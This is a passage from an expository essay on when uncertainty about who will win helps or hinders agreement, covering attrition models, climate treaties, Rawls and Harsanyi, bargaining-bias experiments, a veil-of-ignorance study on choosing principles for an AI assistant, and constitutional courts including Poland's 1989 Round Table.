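| 0 to 10 | 28.6% | 53.3% |

Accurate estimates lead the two sides to tolerate different levels of risk. In the first row, a side that knows winning is worth 0.2 concedes once the accumulated chance of disaster reaches about 2 per cent, while a side that knows it is worth 0.8 would hold out until about 55 per cent. Some sides become more stubborn and others less, but the confrontation ends as soon as one concedes. Sorokin and Winter show that the earlier concessions outweigh the extra stubbornness, even after both sides adjust their strategies.

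Both sides also gain on average from exact knowledge. If they know only the average benefit, each expects a payoff of exactly 1, the same as if it conceded at once, because the danger of the confrontation cancels out everything they hoped to win. With exact knowledge and benefits between 0 and 1, each expects about 1.155, because disaster is less likely and, when they avoid it, the side that values winning more wins.

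Higher stakes have the opposite effect. Sorokin and Winter make low benefits rarer, which raises the average from ½ to ⅔, while each side still knows its own benefit. The chance of peace falls from 87.3 to about 80.6 per cent, and each side's expected payoff falls to about 1.12. So it matters whether a report on disputed territory makes both sides' estimates of its value more accurate or only raises them.

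The result differs from the toss because Ruth and Omar have a deal to lose, while the two sides in the confrontation have none, since neither can make an offer or divide the prize. They learn what they are fighting for rather than which of them is stronger, and this helps one of them decide to stop. Unlike Myerson and Satterthwaite's bargainers, they also can't get a better price by hiding what winning is worth to them.

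The result depends on the two sides starting out alike. From that starting point, a small improvement in only one side's estimate still helps, but half as much as an equal improvement on both sides. More knowledge can make peace less likely when one side knows its own benefit exactly and the other has only a vague idea, almost always estimating that winning is worth about ½. In one such case, the vaguely informed side concedes so early that peace is more than 99.99 per cent likely. If that side also learned its own benefit exactly, the chance of peace would fall to 87.3 per cent.

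Sorokin and Winter also leave out facts that matter to both sides, such as how much oil a disputed field contains. They don't consider a side that prolongs the confrontation while it waits for better information, either. These omissions seriously limit how well their analysis applies to rivals who compete over the same resource and learn about it as they go.

### Climate treaties before and after the facts are in

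In a climate treaty, countries share the costs of cutting emissions, and each may gain by leaving the cuts to others. Economists have studied whether countries should negotiate such treaties before or after they learn how much climate action will benefit them. The better time depends on what the countries learn and how they can respond.

In a 1998 model by Na and Shin, three countries look alike at first but later turn out to benefit by different amounts. Na and Shin found that such countries can do better by negotiating before they learn who will benefit most.

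Suppose, for example, each of three countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 100, and they expect every cut to be worth 40 to each of them. If all three make the cut, each gains 3 × 40 − 100 = 20. If one leaves the deal, the other two would each get benefits of only 80 at a cost of 100, so they would stop cutting too. Each country therefore has a reason to stay, and the total gain is 60.

Now suppose the countries learn before negotiating that every cut is worth 55 to two of them and 10 to the third. The third would lose 70 by joining the others, so it refuses. The other two go ahead without it and gain 10 each, and the third gains 20 from their cuts. The total gain falls to 40. Before the news, when any of the three could turn out to be the third country, each would have expected to gain 13.3 instead of 20.

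The loss disappears if countries can pay each other. The two that benefit most could each give the third country 50 to join, which would leave them with 15 each and the third with 30, for a total of 60 again. Finus and Pintassilgo, who later compared several kinds of uncertainty, also found that payments between countries can offset the harm from learning who benefits. As with the railway that would help only one region, this knowledge is harmful because the winners cannot compensate the losers.

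Countries may instead be uncertain about how much climate action will benefit all of them. Kolstad and Ulph compared countries that learn this before joining a treaty, after joining but before deciding on their emissions, or only after both decisions. They found that learning earlier generally reduces what a treaty can achieve.

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and a cut again costs the country that makes it 100. If a cut is worth 60 to each country, a treaty with two members is enough to make cutting worthwhile, since together they gain 120 from each cut. A third member would do better to leave, because the other two would keep cutting without it. If a cut is worth only 22 to each country, the treaty needs five members.

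| Value of each cut to each country | Members of the treaty | Total gain for all ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 22 | 5 | 600 |
| 60 or 22 with equal odds, and they never learn which before acting | 3 | 930 on average |

If the countries learn the value before negotiating, their total gain averages 800, which is less than 930. Good news about the benefits of action makes the treaty smaller, because fewer members are needed to make the cuts worthwhile. The average gain drops further, to 500, if countries join before learning the value but decide on their cuts afterwards, because only two join and they make cuts only if the value is 60.

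Learning helps if the countries would otherwise do nothing. Suppose a cut is worth either nothing or 18 to each country, with equal odds. On average it is worth 9 to each country, or 90 to all ten, which is less than its cost of 100, so no treaty makes sense without more information. If they learn that the value is 18, six of them form a treaty and the ten countries gain a total of 480. Since this happens half the time, learning is worth 240 on average. The uninformed countries are in the same position as the 60 voters who turned down free trade because they expected to lose.

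Learning also helps if countries can choose how much to cut and the number of members stays the same, because countries can then match their cuts to the benefits. In a standard version of the model, each further cut costs more than the last, and a treaty has three members however large the benefits are. The total gain is then proportional to the square of the benefit per unit cut. If that benefit is equally likely to be 1 or 3, countries that know only the average of 2 get a gain proportional to 4. Countries that know the true figure get an average gain proportional to (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which is 25 per cent more.

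All these treaty examples assume risk-neutral countries, so they leave out the value of insurance. Risk aversion would strengthen the case for negotiating early when countries don't know which of them will benefit. It would add much less when they would gain or lose together, because they would have little risk to trade.

### How to tell whether learning will help

To judge a piece of news, ask what the parties would do without it. If they would sign a deal that some of them would reject afterwards, the news is dangerous. If they would do nothing, or would act in a way that only suits average conditions, the news may help. These features of the situation usually decide which effect is larger:

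| Feature | Learning is more likely to harm | Learning is more likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| What the news reveals | Who will gain at the others' expense | Which action will benefit everyone |
| The choice without the news | A deal that all would sign | No deal, or a costly fight |
| Payments between winners and losers | Impossible, or easy to cancel | Possible and binding |
| Use of the news | Nobody can produce more with it | People can prepare or change their plans |
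| Who already knows | Nobody | Some people, whose secure gains leave worse odds for the rest |

The order of signing and learning can matter more than any row of the table. If the parties can sign a binding deal that covers every outcome they foresee, they should usually sign first and then learn as much as they can. The main reason to wait is that they may not yet understand what they are dividing and could regret the terms.

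If they can't sign such a deal yet, they have to compare the two effects. Suppose two rival states can test a new technology together, and the results will show both how to make it safer and which state is ahead. If the states value resources as Ruth and Omar do under the square-root rule, and face the same odds and stakes, a safety improvement worth 5 per cent of the total wouldn't make up for losing the chance to share, but one worth 20 per cent would. If they could design the test to reveal only the safety information, they could make the technology safer and still negotiate without knowing who was ahead.

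## Whether uncertainty makes a deal fair

When Ruth and Omar agree before the toss to split whatever they get, both gain by their own standards. Many people would also call the deal fair because neither could have written the terms to suit the winner without knowing who the winner would be. Set out in steps, the argument is:

- People can tilt terms in their own favour only if they know which terms will favour them.
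- People who don't know what position they will hold don't know which terms will favour them.
- Terms are fair if everyone they affect accepts them and nobody has tilted them.
- So terms that people accept without knowing their positions are fair.

Rawls's theory relies on this kind of reasoning. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that he thought rational and moral people behind the veil of ignorance would seek fair principles.

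All three premises are open to doubt for real parties. A party that would lose less by walking away may get better terms even if it has no idea who will be stronger. Most parties know something about their future positions, even if only the odds. And a deal may affect people who never had a chance to accept or refuse it.

### Equal odds or no odds

Harsanyi and Rawls avoided these problems by imagining people who know far less than any real party, but they disagreed about what those people would choose.

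Harsanyi's chooser compares rules for a whole society. She knows what life would be like in every position, including how much the person in it would enjoy it, and she assumes that she is equally likely to end up in any of them. Harsanyi adds that a rational person facing a gamble picks the option with the highest expected utility. If a rule gives the *n* members of the society utilities of u₁ to uₙ, her expected utility is

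(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

This is the average utility of everyone in the society, so she picks the rule with the highest average. Harsanyi concluded that an impartial person would be a utilitarian.

Rawls argued that people behind the veil would not know their odds of ending up in any given position. Their choice would also be final, even if they ended up badly placed. He argued that they would therefore compare rules by how well each treats the people at the bottom, a policy economists call maximin. His principles of justice put equal basic liberties first. They then allow social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", as quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*.

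Suppose a society has three groups of equal size and can adopt one of three rules. The numbers are utilities, so they already account for the declining value of extra resources.

| Rule | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 10 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Flat | 25 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Mixed | 24 | 60 | 90 | 58 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks the steep rule over the flat one. Rawls's main objection is that this treats a society like one person. Someone who accepts a bad year for the sake of a better one gets both years. Under the steep rule, two-thirds of the people live at 10 so that others can live at 100, and the people at 10 get nothing in return. Harsanyi's chooser gambles on which position they will get, but someone is certain to end up in each one.

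The economist Amartya Sen also objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's formula describe which gambles a person would accept, but may not measure how well that person's life goes. If they don't, the highest average utility isn't necessarily the greatest welfare.

Maximin selects the flat rule over the mixed one because the worst-off group gains one unit, even though the other two groups lose 30 and 55. Harsanyi's main objection to Rawls is that maximin gives results like this. (Rawls compares positions by goods such as income and rights, not by utility, but the same pattern can arise.) Harsanyi also pointed out that a person who always prepared for the worst could never cross a road. Rawls replied that maximin isn't a rule for daily life. He thought it suited choices where people have no reliable odds, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and might otherwise end up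 in an intolerable position. In the table, the two minimums are nearly equal, so these conditions give little support to the flat rule.

Both theories approve of Ruth and Omar's pool, but they can disagree if pooling is wasteful. Harsanyi's chooser would accept it as long as it wasted less than 12.5 of the 125 units, because each person would still get more than the 56.25 that the gamble is worth. A chooser who looked only at the worse-off person would accept a loss of almost 75 units, because each person would still get more than the 25 that the worse-off person would have without the pool.

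### When the odds are known and unequal

The toss fits Harsanyi's theory well. Ruth and Omar each have an even chance of either position, so each can promote their own interests only by giving both positions equal weight. But if the coin is biased and Ruth has an 80 per cent chance of getting the 100 units, she maximises her expected utility by giving that position four times as much weight as the other. She then has reason to prefer terms that favour whoever gets the 100 units, even though she is still uncertain who that will be.

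The two great powers in Forethought's example show how much the terms can favor one side. The shares that an even split of the surplus would give them can be calculated from Forethought's figures, though Forethought doesn't list them.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its share of the total, logarithm | Its share of the total, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 58% | 80% |
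| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 99% | 96% | 99% |

Under the square-root rule, each side's share is almost exactly its chance of winning. Under the logarithmic rule, the weaker side's share is larger than its chance of winning because the favourite is so afraid of losing. Both powers gain from every deal in the table, and neither knows who would have won. But someone who thinks fairness means equal shares would reject the last row, and someone who thinks shares should match the odds would object to the middle rows of the logarithmic column, where the favourite gets too little.

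So uncertainty doesn't determine which standard of fairness the parties should use. But the choice matters less when the odds are close to even, because equal shares and shares that match the odds are nearly the same.

Even odds aren't enough to make a deal fair, though, if one side is more afraid of losing. Suppose each power has a 50 per cent chance, but the first values every unit equally and the second values its units by their logarithm. An even split of the surplus gives the first power about 7,450 units and the second about 2,550. The second gets only about a quarter of the total because it is more cautious. Rawls's veil would prevent this, since his parties don't know their own psychological leanings. Real negotiators usually know theirs and may guess the other side's.

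The source of the odds also matters. A power might be the favourite because it invested more, because it happens to have useful minerals, or because it stole the other's designs. The model gives the same shares in all three cases. Someone who believes that the investor deserves its advantage may accept its getting 70 per cent but still think the thief should get no more than half.

### People outside the deal

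Forethought's basic case for early deals is the same as for any voluntary commitment, which is that the parties improve their own prospects "and nobody else is hurt". But uncertainty about who will win does nothing to guarantee that people outside the deal are not hurt.

Suppose two builders are the only bidders for a town's new bridge, which will cost 80 to build. If they compete, the winner will charge 100 and make a profit of 20. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects a profit of 10. Before the bidding, they agree that one will charge 150 while the other stays away, and that they will share the profit of 70 equally. Each now makes 35 for certain. The builders had equal odds of winning, neither has set terms that favor itself, and both are much better off. But the town, which had no say in the agreement, pays 50 more for its bridge.

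Rawls and Harsanyi avoid this problem by definition, because their choosers might turn out to be anyone affected by the rules, whereas the builders know they won't be taxpayers in the town. Two great powers making a deal likewise know they won't be one of the smaller countries it affects. Those countries may have claims on the resources being divided, and some may have won concessions from both powers while the powers competed for allies. Forethought suggests that outsiders could still benefit, because two powers with different systems give people somewhere else to go and prevent a single ruler from imposing one set of values on everyone. But those benefits depend on what the powers do after signing, and the outsiders still have no say over the terms.

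### A contract that nobody signed

After the toss, Omar might tell Ruth that she ought to share because she would have agreed to pool if he had asked her in time. Dworkin's objection to Rawls explains why this doesn't bind her. Suppose the owner of a painting doesn't know its value and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but discovers on Tuesday that it is a masterpiece. A buyer can't then claim it for $100 by arguing that the owner would have accepted that price the day before. An offer on Monday would have been bad luck for the owner, but he didn't receive one, so he has no obligation to sell at that price.

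Omar could answer, as Rawls's defenders do, that Ruth's willingness to pool before the toss is evidence that pooling is fair, and that she should share for that reason. Ruth would then have to argue about fairness, because pointing out that she never signed would no longer settle the matter.

It is also unclear how much of their knowledge people should imagine away. Suppose the first great power's chance of winning has risen from 50 to 90 per cent. With logarithmic utility and an even split of the surplus, it would have agreed to half of the total at the beginning but would demand about 70 per cent now. If the first power's odds reflect an old advantage in size, the second might want to go back to a time before either country existed. The contract that the parties "would have signed" depends on the date, so they need a reason to choose one date. An appeal to fairness can supply that reason,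 but then the case for the deal rests mostly on fairness rather than on the imaginary contract.

An actual early deal has neither difficulty, because the parties did consent, on a particular date and with the information they had then. Their consent gives the loser a complaint against a winner who breaks the agreement, but it doesn't show that the terms were fair. A party with a 1 per cent chance of winning may freely accept 4 per cent of the total because every alternative is worse.

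### Bargainers who know who they are

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from a bargain without a veil of ignorance. The bargainers know their identities, talents and advantages, and each cares only about their own utility. Gauthier hoped to show that even selfish people have reason to accept moral limits, because others will refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't.

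For two people, his solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could gain, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. Suppose Ruth and Omar can produce 10 extra units together after the toss. If each of them values every unit equally, each could gain at most 10, so each gets 5. Ruth ends up with 105 and Omar with 30. The split doesn't depend on whether the coin could have favoured Omar, though that would matter to Rawls.

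Gauthier does limit which advantages count in the bargaining. His Lockean proviso excludes any that people gained by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, unless this was necessary to avoid a loss of their own. If Ruth had 100 units only because she had taken 40 from Omar, the bargaining would start with Ruth at 60 and Omar at 65. They would then split the extra 10 and finish with 65 and 70.

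Most early deals resemble Gauthier's bargain more than Rawls's, because the parties know who they are and bring their advantages with them. But Gauthier's proviso would greatly change the two-power deal. The favourite's bargaining strength there is its chance of seizing nearly everything and leaving the other side with 1 unit. If that would leave the other side worse off than if it had no rival, the proviso bars the favourite from counting that chance, and the favourite can no longer justify claiming 96 per cent. However, rivals would have to accept the proviso before they bargained, and a favourite that cared only about its own utility would need a reason to do so.

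Dworkin's objection also applies to Gauthier, because the bargaining session that Gauthier describes never took place. Gauthier answers that living by its terms would bring society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may appeal to people who already value voluntary association, but it gives a purely selfish person little reason to comply. His theory also doesn't protect people who have nothing to offer in exchange. Rawls's parties would want to protect such people, since any party might turn out to be one of them.

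### How a role changes what seems fair

Even if ignorance can't make terms fair, it may help people agree on what is fair. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by the psychologists Messick and Sentis on pay for unequal work. One person had worked seven hours for $25, and another had worked ten. On average, people who were told they had worked the ten hours thought the pay for ten hours should be $35.24, while those told they had worked the seven thought it should be $30.29. Pay in proportion to hours would have been $35.71, and equal pay would have been $25. Both principles are defensible, and people leaned towards the one that favoured them.

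*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same three researchers and Colin Camerer, tested whether knowing one's side makes agreement harder. Pairs of students negotiated over a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Everyone read the same 27 pages of testimony. They wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and what they thought the judge had awarded, with a bonus for guessing within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and each side paid $25,000 in fees. (The students received or paid $1 for every $10,000 in the case.)

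Some students learned which side they were on before they read the case. Others read it and recorded their judgments first, then learned their side just before negotiating. Both groups knew their role while they bargained, so they differed only in whether they knew it while forming an opinion. Students who knew their role from the start settled less often. In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) gives the hypothesis behind the design, which is that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate one has already made.

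Earlier experiments had shown that people with more biased estimates were less likely to settle, but stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. The new experiment varied when people learned their roles, so stubbornness could explain its result only if the group that learned early happened to contain more stubborn people.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less frequent, but the drop was much smaller than in the original. When they combined the old and new evidence in a Bayesian analysis, which weighs competing hypotheses by how well they fit the data, the hypothesis of no effect received most of the support. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous, because the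 effect was in the same direction and they could trace it to how people weighed the legal arguments. Together, the two studies make it plausible that early knowledge of one's role hinders settlement, but the original study probably exaggerates how much.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Spamann (2024) notes that practising lawyers' predictions lean towards their own side, but lawyers can choose which side to work for and may choose the one they already believe in. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, which also found self-serving judgments of fairness. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports that strikes in simulated wage talks lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair wage were more biased.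 More background information about the dispute increased the bias, perhaps because it gave each side more facts to choose from.

### Listing one's own weaknesses

People who already know their role can correct for some of this bias. In *Creating Convergence*, 98 business students negotiated the motorcycle case after learning their roles. Half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

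| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Simply telling people about the bias had no effect in earlier work by the same team. Participants expected the other side to have the bias but thought they were immune themselves.

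Bad forecasts don't fully explain the failures. Failing to settle cost each pair $50,000 in fees, so if both sides had cared only about money, some settlement would have suited both at the outset unless the plaintiff's forecast exceeded the defendant's by more than $50,000. Among the pairs that failed to settle, the forecasts differed by $41,800 on average. Some of these pairs may have rejected profitable terms because they thought them unfair, or held out until they had already spent most of the fees. Babcock and colleagues caution that the students may have acted on the hint about how to behave, and that real litigants have other motives, such as setting a precedent.

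Listing weaknesses worked in the motorcycle case because both sides could still save money by settling. Ruth and Omar have no surplus left after the toss, so it can't replace an early deal for them, though it might help if they could still produce 10 extra units together. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, models a similar situation, in which people with unequal fallbacks hold different views of what is fair. One person proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. Talks break down in her model when the proposer doesn't realize that his own view is biased. If Ruth knew that having 100 units had biased her view of what was fair, she could foresee that Omar would reject a low offer, and she could offer him more.

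The evidence that people feel more entitled to a position they have earned is weaker. In 1994, Hoffman and colleagues ran an influential experiment using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Players who had earned the right to make the offer kept more for themselves than players who got it by chance. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three further experiments with more than 1,250 people, none of which reproduced this result. So Ruth might not demand more just because she thinks skill won her the 100 units.

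Some kinds of ignorance can make people less fair. In another version of the ultimatum game, *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* found that offers became less generous as the researchers removed information, and that people accepted unfair offers more often. People who lack the facts to recognize a bad offer are easier to exploit, whereas people who don't know their own future position have a selfish reason to care about both positions.

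### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

In the bargaining experiments, people learned their roles at different times, but everyone knew their role by the time they negotiated. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had some people choose without knowing their position. Across five online studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. Some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group, either to help the players with the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richest fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and others didn't.

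In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. The odds of that choice were 2.6 times as high in the second study, which had 890 participants, and 2.2 times as high in a version where people steered a figure around a virtual orchard. They were 9.3 times as high in the first study, but it was small and its margin of error runs from 2.7 to 37.6. The fifth study, which labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and described them only with charts, showed no clear effect. Weidinger and colleagues connect this with a suggestion by Huang, Greene and Bazerman that the veil works by prompting spontaneous "microphilosophizing". People may do less of it when the principles aren't put into words.

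These choices fit Rawls's theory, but they could also fit Harsanyi's, which predicts that people behind a veil would maximize average utility rather than the total return. A few extra trees may matter more to someone with a poor field than many extra trees matter to someone with a rich one, so a person who wanted the highest average utility could also choose to help the worst-off. In other experiments, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, Frohlich and colleagues found that people favoured guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then pursuing a larger total. The tree-harvesting studies didn't offer that compromise.

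Caution doesn't seem to explain most of the choices. In the first study, measures of people's attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in what they chose behind the veil, while references to fairness in their explanations accounted for 51.2 per cent. This comparison is biased towards fairness, since people explained their choices afterwards and may have been justifying them. An earlier experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch provides better evidence. People behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off position when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. Choosers faced risk in both cases, so the difference suggests that they also cared about the others.

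Weidinger and colleagues then tested whether the choices lasted. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The revealing answers came from people whose original principle had helped them but no longer would. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off without knowing their field stood by that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent. The veil made no clear difference to whether people stood by their choice in the fifth study, or in the fourth, where participants knew that the rest of their group were computer players.

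Part of the gap between 66 and 30 per cent may reflect who chose the principle. Someone who knew she had a poor field and chose to help poor fields may only have been helping herself, which would explain why she changed her mind when she got a rich one. People who chose without knowing their field had less opportunity to be selfish, so those who picked the same principle probably included more who believed in it. The veil could then produce the gap without making anyone more committed to their choice.

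Standing by a principle was also easy in this test. The extra round was hypothetical, so doing so cost participants no money, and the largest harvesting bonus in the first study was £1.50. Ruth, by contrast, would have to hand over 37.5 of her 100 units.

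## Constitutions written before anyone knows who will govern

People who draft a constitution decide how a country will choose its rulers and what those rulers may do to the losers, so they have far more at stake than players dividing a harvest of virtual trees. If uncertainty about future power makes people accept limits on power, it should do so when they write constitutions, which is why constitution writing has become the main historical test of the claim.

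### What drafters know about their strength

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan named the veil of uncertainty in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argued, as Buchanan and Tullock had in *The Calculus of Consent*, that drafters will choose impartially if the rules are too general and lasting for them to predict who will gain.

Vermeule, a legal scholar, objects that drafters of lasting rules still know a good deal about the near future. Suppose a party is certain to govern for the next two years, after which each side is equally likely to govern. It can adopt a neutral rule or one that transfers 10 units a year from the opposition to the government. The partisan rule gives it 20 units in the first two years, and the later gains and losses average out to zero. Making the rule permanent adds risk, but the average gain is still 20. If the party cares less about distant years,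 the risk hardly matters.

The American constitutional convention of 1787 gives some support to this objection. Gouverneur Morris argued that no delegate should fight for his own state, because none could say whether he or his children would be living there the following year. But as Vermeule notes, many delegates still pursued their states' short-term interests, and the convention had to settle the major questions partly by open bargaining.

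In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski distinguished three cases, based on what the drafters of a constitution know about each side's strength. If everyone knows that one side is stronger, that side writes rules to suit itself, and they tend to last only as long as its advantage does. If everyone knows that the sides are equally strong, each fights for the rules that favour it and neither can impose them, so the country may get a long conflict or a stopgap constitution. If nobody knows who is stronger, all sides want protection in case they lose, so they agree on checks and balances. Przeworski expected these constitutions to last longest.

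The second case shows that people can be equally strong and still know which rules will help them. A party with voters spread thinly across the country knows it would gain from proportional representation, even if it has no idea whether it will win.

Poland's constitution of 1921 was written when there was already a favourite for president. Opponents of Józef Piłsudski, the country's leading soldier and statesman, expected him to win the office, so they made it weak. He declined to stand for it and seized power in a coup in 1926.

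### Courts as insurance

Many constitutions allow a court to strike down laws that violate them, a power called judicial review. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, argues that politicians create a court that can overrule them as insurance against losing office. A party that may end up in opposition wants a court where it can challenge the government, whereas one that expects to govern prefers to be unconstrained.

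For a simple version of the theory, imagine that a government without a court could do things worth 20 units to itself that would cost the opposition 50. A party with a probability *p* of governing gains on average from having a court if

50 × (1 − p) > 20 × p,

which is true when *p* is below about 71 per cent. If two parties have chances of 60 and 40 per cent, both want a court. At 80 and 20 per cent, only the weaker one does. Overconfidence can prevent agreement here too, since neither party wants a court if each is 75 per cent sure that it will win.

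Ginsburg says that the theory doesn't require risk aversion. That is true in this example because the abuses hurt the opposition more than they help the government. If the abuses only moved 50 units from one side to the other, two risk-neutral parties would never both gain from preventing them.

French politicians behaved much as the theory predicts. Charles de Gaulle was confident of his popularity when he had the 1958 constitution drafted, and it allowed only a few office-holders to refer laws to the new Constitutional Council. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party led a coalition, extended this right to minority groups in parliament, and the opposition has used it often since. In Italy, Communists and Socialists in the assembly that wrote the post-war constitution opposed a constitutional court, arguing that it would violate popular sovereignty. They championed it once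 they were in opposition. The Christian Democrats, who won the 1948 election, were slower to act, and the court didn't begin work until 1956.

It is usually possible to find a few cases that fit a theory, so Ginsburg also compared 18 constitutional courts in former communist countries. This region is a promising place to look because, as Raudla (2015) points out in *The Thickness of the Veil of Uncertainty and Its Effects on Constitution-Making*, these countries were moving to multi-party politics and a market economy at the same time, which made it hard for drafters to forecast their own positions.

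Ginsburg measured the leading party's dominance by its lead over the second-largest party, as a share of seats in parliament. He then looked at whether dominance went with weaker courts, meaning those with fewer judges, shorter terms and less public access. He treated a larger court as stronger because more judges should reach more accurate decisions. The rival theory is that drafters create courts to make their promises to each other believable. It predicts the opposite pattern, because smaller parties would need a strong court most when they face a dominant party.

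The results support the insurance explanation. Courts had about one fewer judge for every 10 percentage points added to the leading party's lead. Judges' terms were also shorter and access to the court was narrower where one party dominated, but with only 18 countries, these two patterns could easily be due to chance. An index combining all three features gave a clearer result. Even for court size, the leading party's dominance accounts for only about a quarter of the differences between countries.

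Some of the data are also doubtful. Ginsburg lists Poland's court under its 1997 constitution as having 12 judges with eight-year terms, but those figures come from an earlier law. The 1997 constitution provides for 15 judges with nine-year terms. Correcting the number of judges would slightly strengthen his result.

A much larger study, Ginsburg and Versteeg's *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), points the same way. It used data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. It compared each country with itself at other times, which removes the influence of the country's unchanging characteristics, and allowed for countries affecting one another. It found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of judicial review, but no general evidence that adoption results from federalism or the spread of ideas or international norms.

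Insurance against electoral defeat can't be the whole explanation. *Models of Constitutional Review*, by Ginsburg and Versteeg, reports that nearly three-quarters of constitutions in force now provide for judicial review, including those of many countries that aren't democracies, although Ginsburg wrote in 2002 that autocrats have no need for it. Poland's tribunal is one of the cases that fit the insurance explanation poorly. *Constitutional Court of Poland* (Garlicki 2021), which discusses the tribunal in response to Ginsburg's theory, dates its beginnings to 1982, when the communists were running the country under martial law and had no election to fear. They did keep the tribunal weak, and parliament could override its rulings by a two-thirds vote until the 1997 constitution ended that power.

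### Looking for uncertainty in the text

Ginsburg used election results to infer what drafters expected. Imbeau and Jacob (2015), in *Behind a Veil of Ignorance?*, tried to infer it from the constitutions themselves. They reasoned that drafters are less sure of keeping political office than of keeping their wealth or expertise. Uncertain drafters should therefore find it easiest to agree on rules about political authority, especially rules about what one person or body can make another do.

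Their team broke 16 constitutions into statements that give someone a power or deny it, an average of 565 per constitution, and trained coders classified each statement. On average, 75 per cent of the statements were about authority, ranging from 62 per cent in Switzerland to 85 per cent in the United States. Statements about one body's authority over another, which combine the two features that Imbeau and Jacob associate with uncertainty, made up 36 per cent. This share tended to be higher in more democratic countries, where they would expect politicians to be less sure of staying in office.

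This method can't show that uncertainty produces restraint, because it measures uncertainty by assuming that it is linked to a constitution's content. A constitution might be full of rules about authority simply because that is what constitutions are for. About 4 per cent of the statements denied anyone a power, which is surprisingly low if uncertain drafters mainly wanted to limit each other.

The book's nine case studies add the history behind the texts. *Testing the “Veil of Ignorance” Hypothesis in Constitutional Choice* (Strauß, 2015), the case study of West Germany's Basic Law of 1949, finds only mixed evidence for the book's predictions. More than 97 per cent of the statements grant powers, and the effect of uncertainty is hard to isolate because so many parties could block the text.

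The German case is difficult for Brennan and Buchanan too. The drafters called their work a "basic law" because they expected a proper constitution to replace it when Germany reunified. They had less reason than most to think about the distant future, yet they created a powerful constitutional court and barred amendments to some principles. Uncertainty about who would govern may still have helped, since the first election gave the two largest groups 139 and 131 seats. But these limits on government could have come from the drafters' memory of the Nazis dismantling the previous democratic constitution, or from the demands of the Western Allies, who had to approve the new one.

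### Poland's Round Table

After strikes in 1988, Poland's communist government agreed to talks with Solidarity, the trade union it had banned six years earlier. The talks, called the Round Table, ran from February to April 1989 and produced an agreement to hold a partly free election.

The communists and their allies would keep 299 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, and independent candidates could compete for the other 161. All 100 seats in a new Senate would be open. The two houses would jointly elect a president with strong powers, a post that both sides expected to go to the communist leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski. Overriding a Senate veto would take 307 votes in the Sejm, so the government's bloc couldn't do it alone.

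The communists expected to lose many of the open seats, but neither side foresaw what happened in June:

| | Seats in the Sejm | Seats in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Communist party | 173 | 0 |
| Peasant and Democratic parties, allied with the communists | 103 | 0 |
| Smaller Catholic groups, allied with the communists | 23 | 0 |
| Solidarity | 161 | 99 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 |

The agreement had protected the communists even against this result. If Solidarity had won every open seat, it would still have had only 261 votes for president, against 299 for the communists and their allies. But the agreement did not stop those allies from changing sides. In August the Peasant and Democratic parties joined Solidarity, giving it 264 votes in the Sejm, a majority, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc.

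Solidarity at first kept to the agreement and even helped the government carry it out. The government had put 35 prominent figures, including the prime minister, on a national list without opponents. They needed only half of the votes, but so many voters crossed out their names that 33 of them failed. The election law had no provision for filling their seats, so Solidarity accepted a rule change between the two rounds of voting that let the government fill them. In July Jaruzelski became president by a single vote, after several Solidarity members deliberately spoiled their ballots. The rest of the deal didn't last. Jaruzelski left office in December 1990, less than two years into a six-year term, and Poland held a fully free parliamentary election in 1991.

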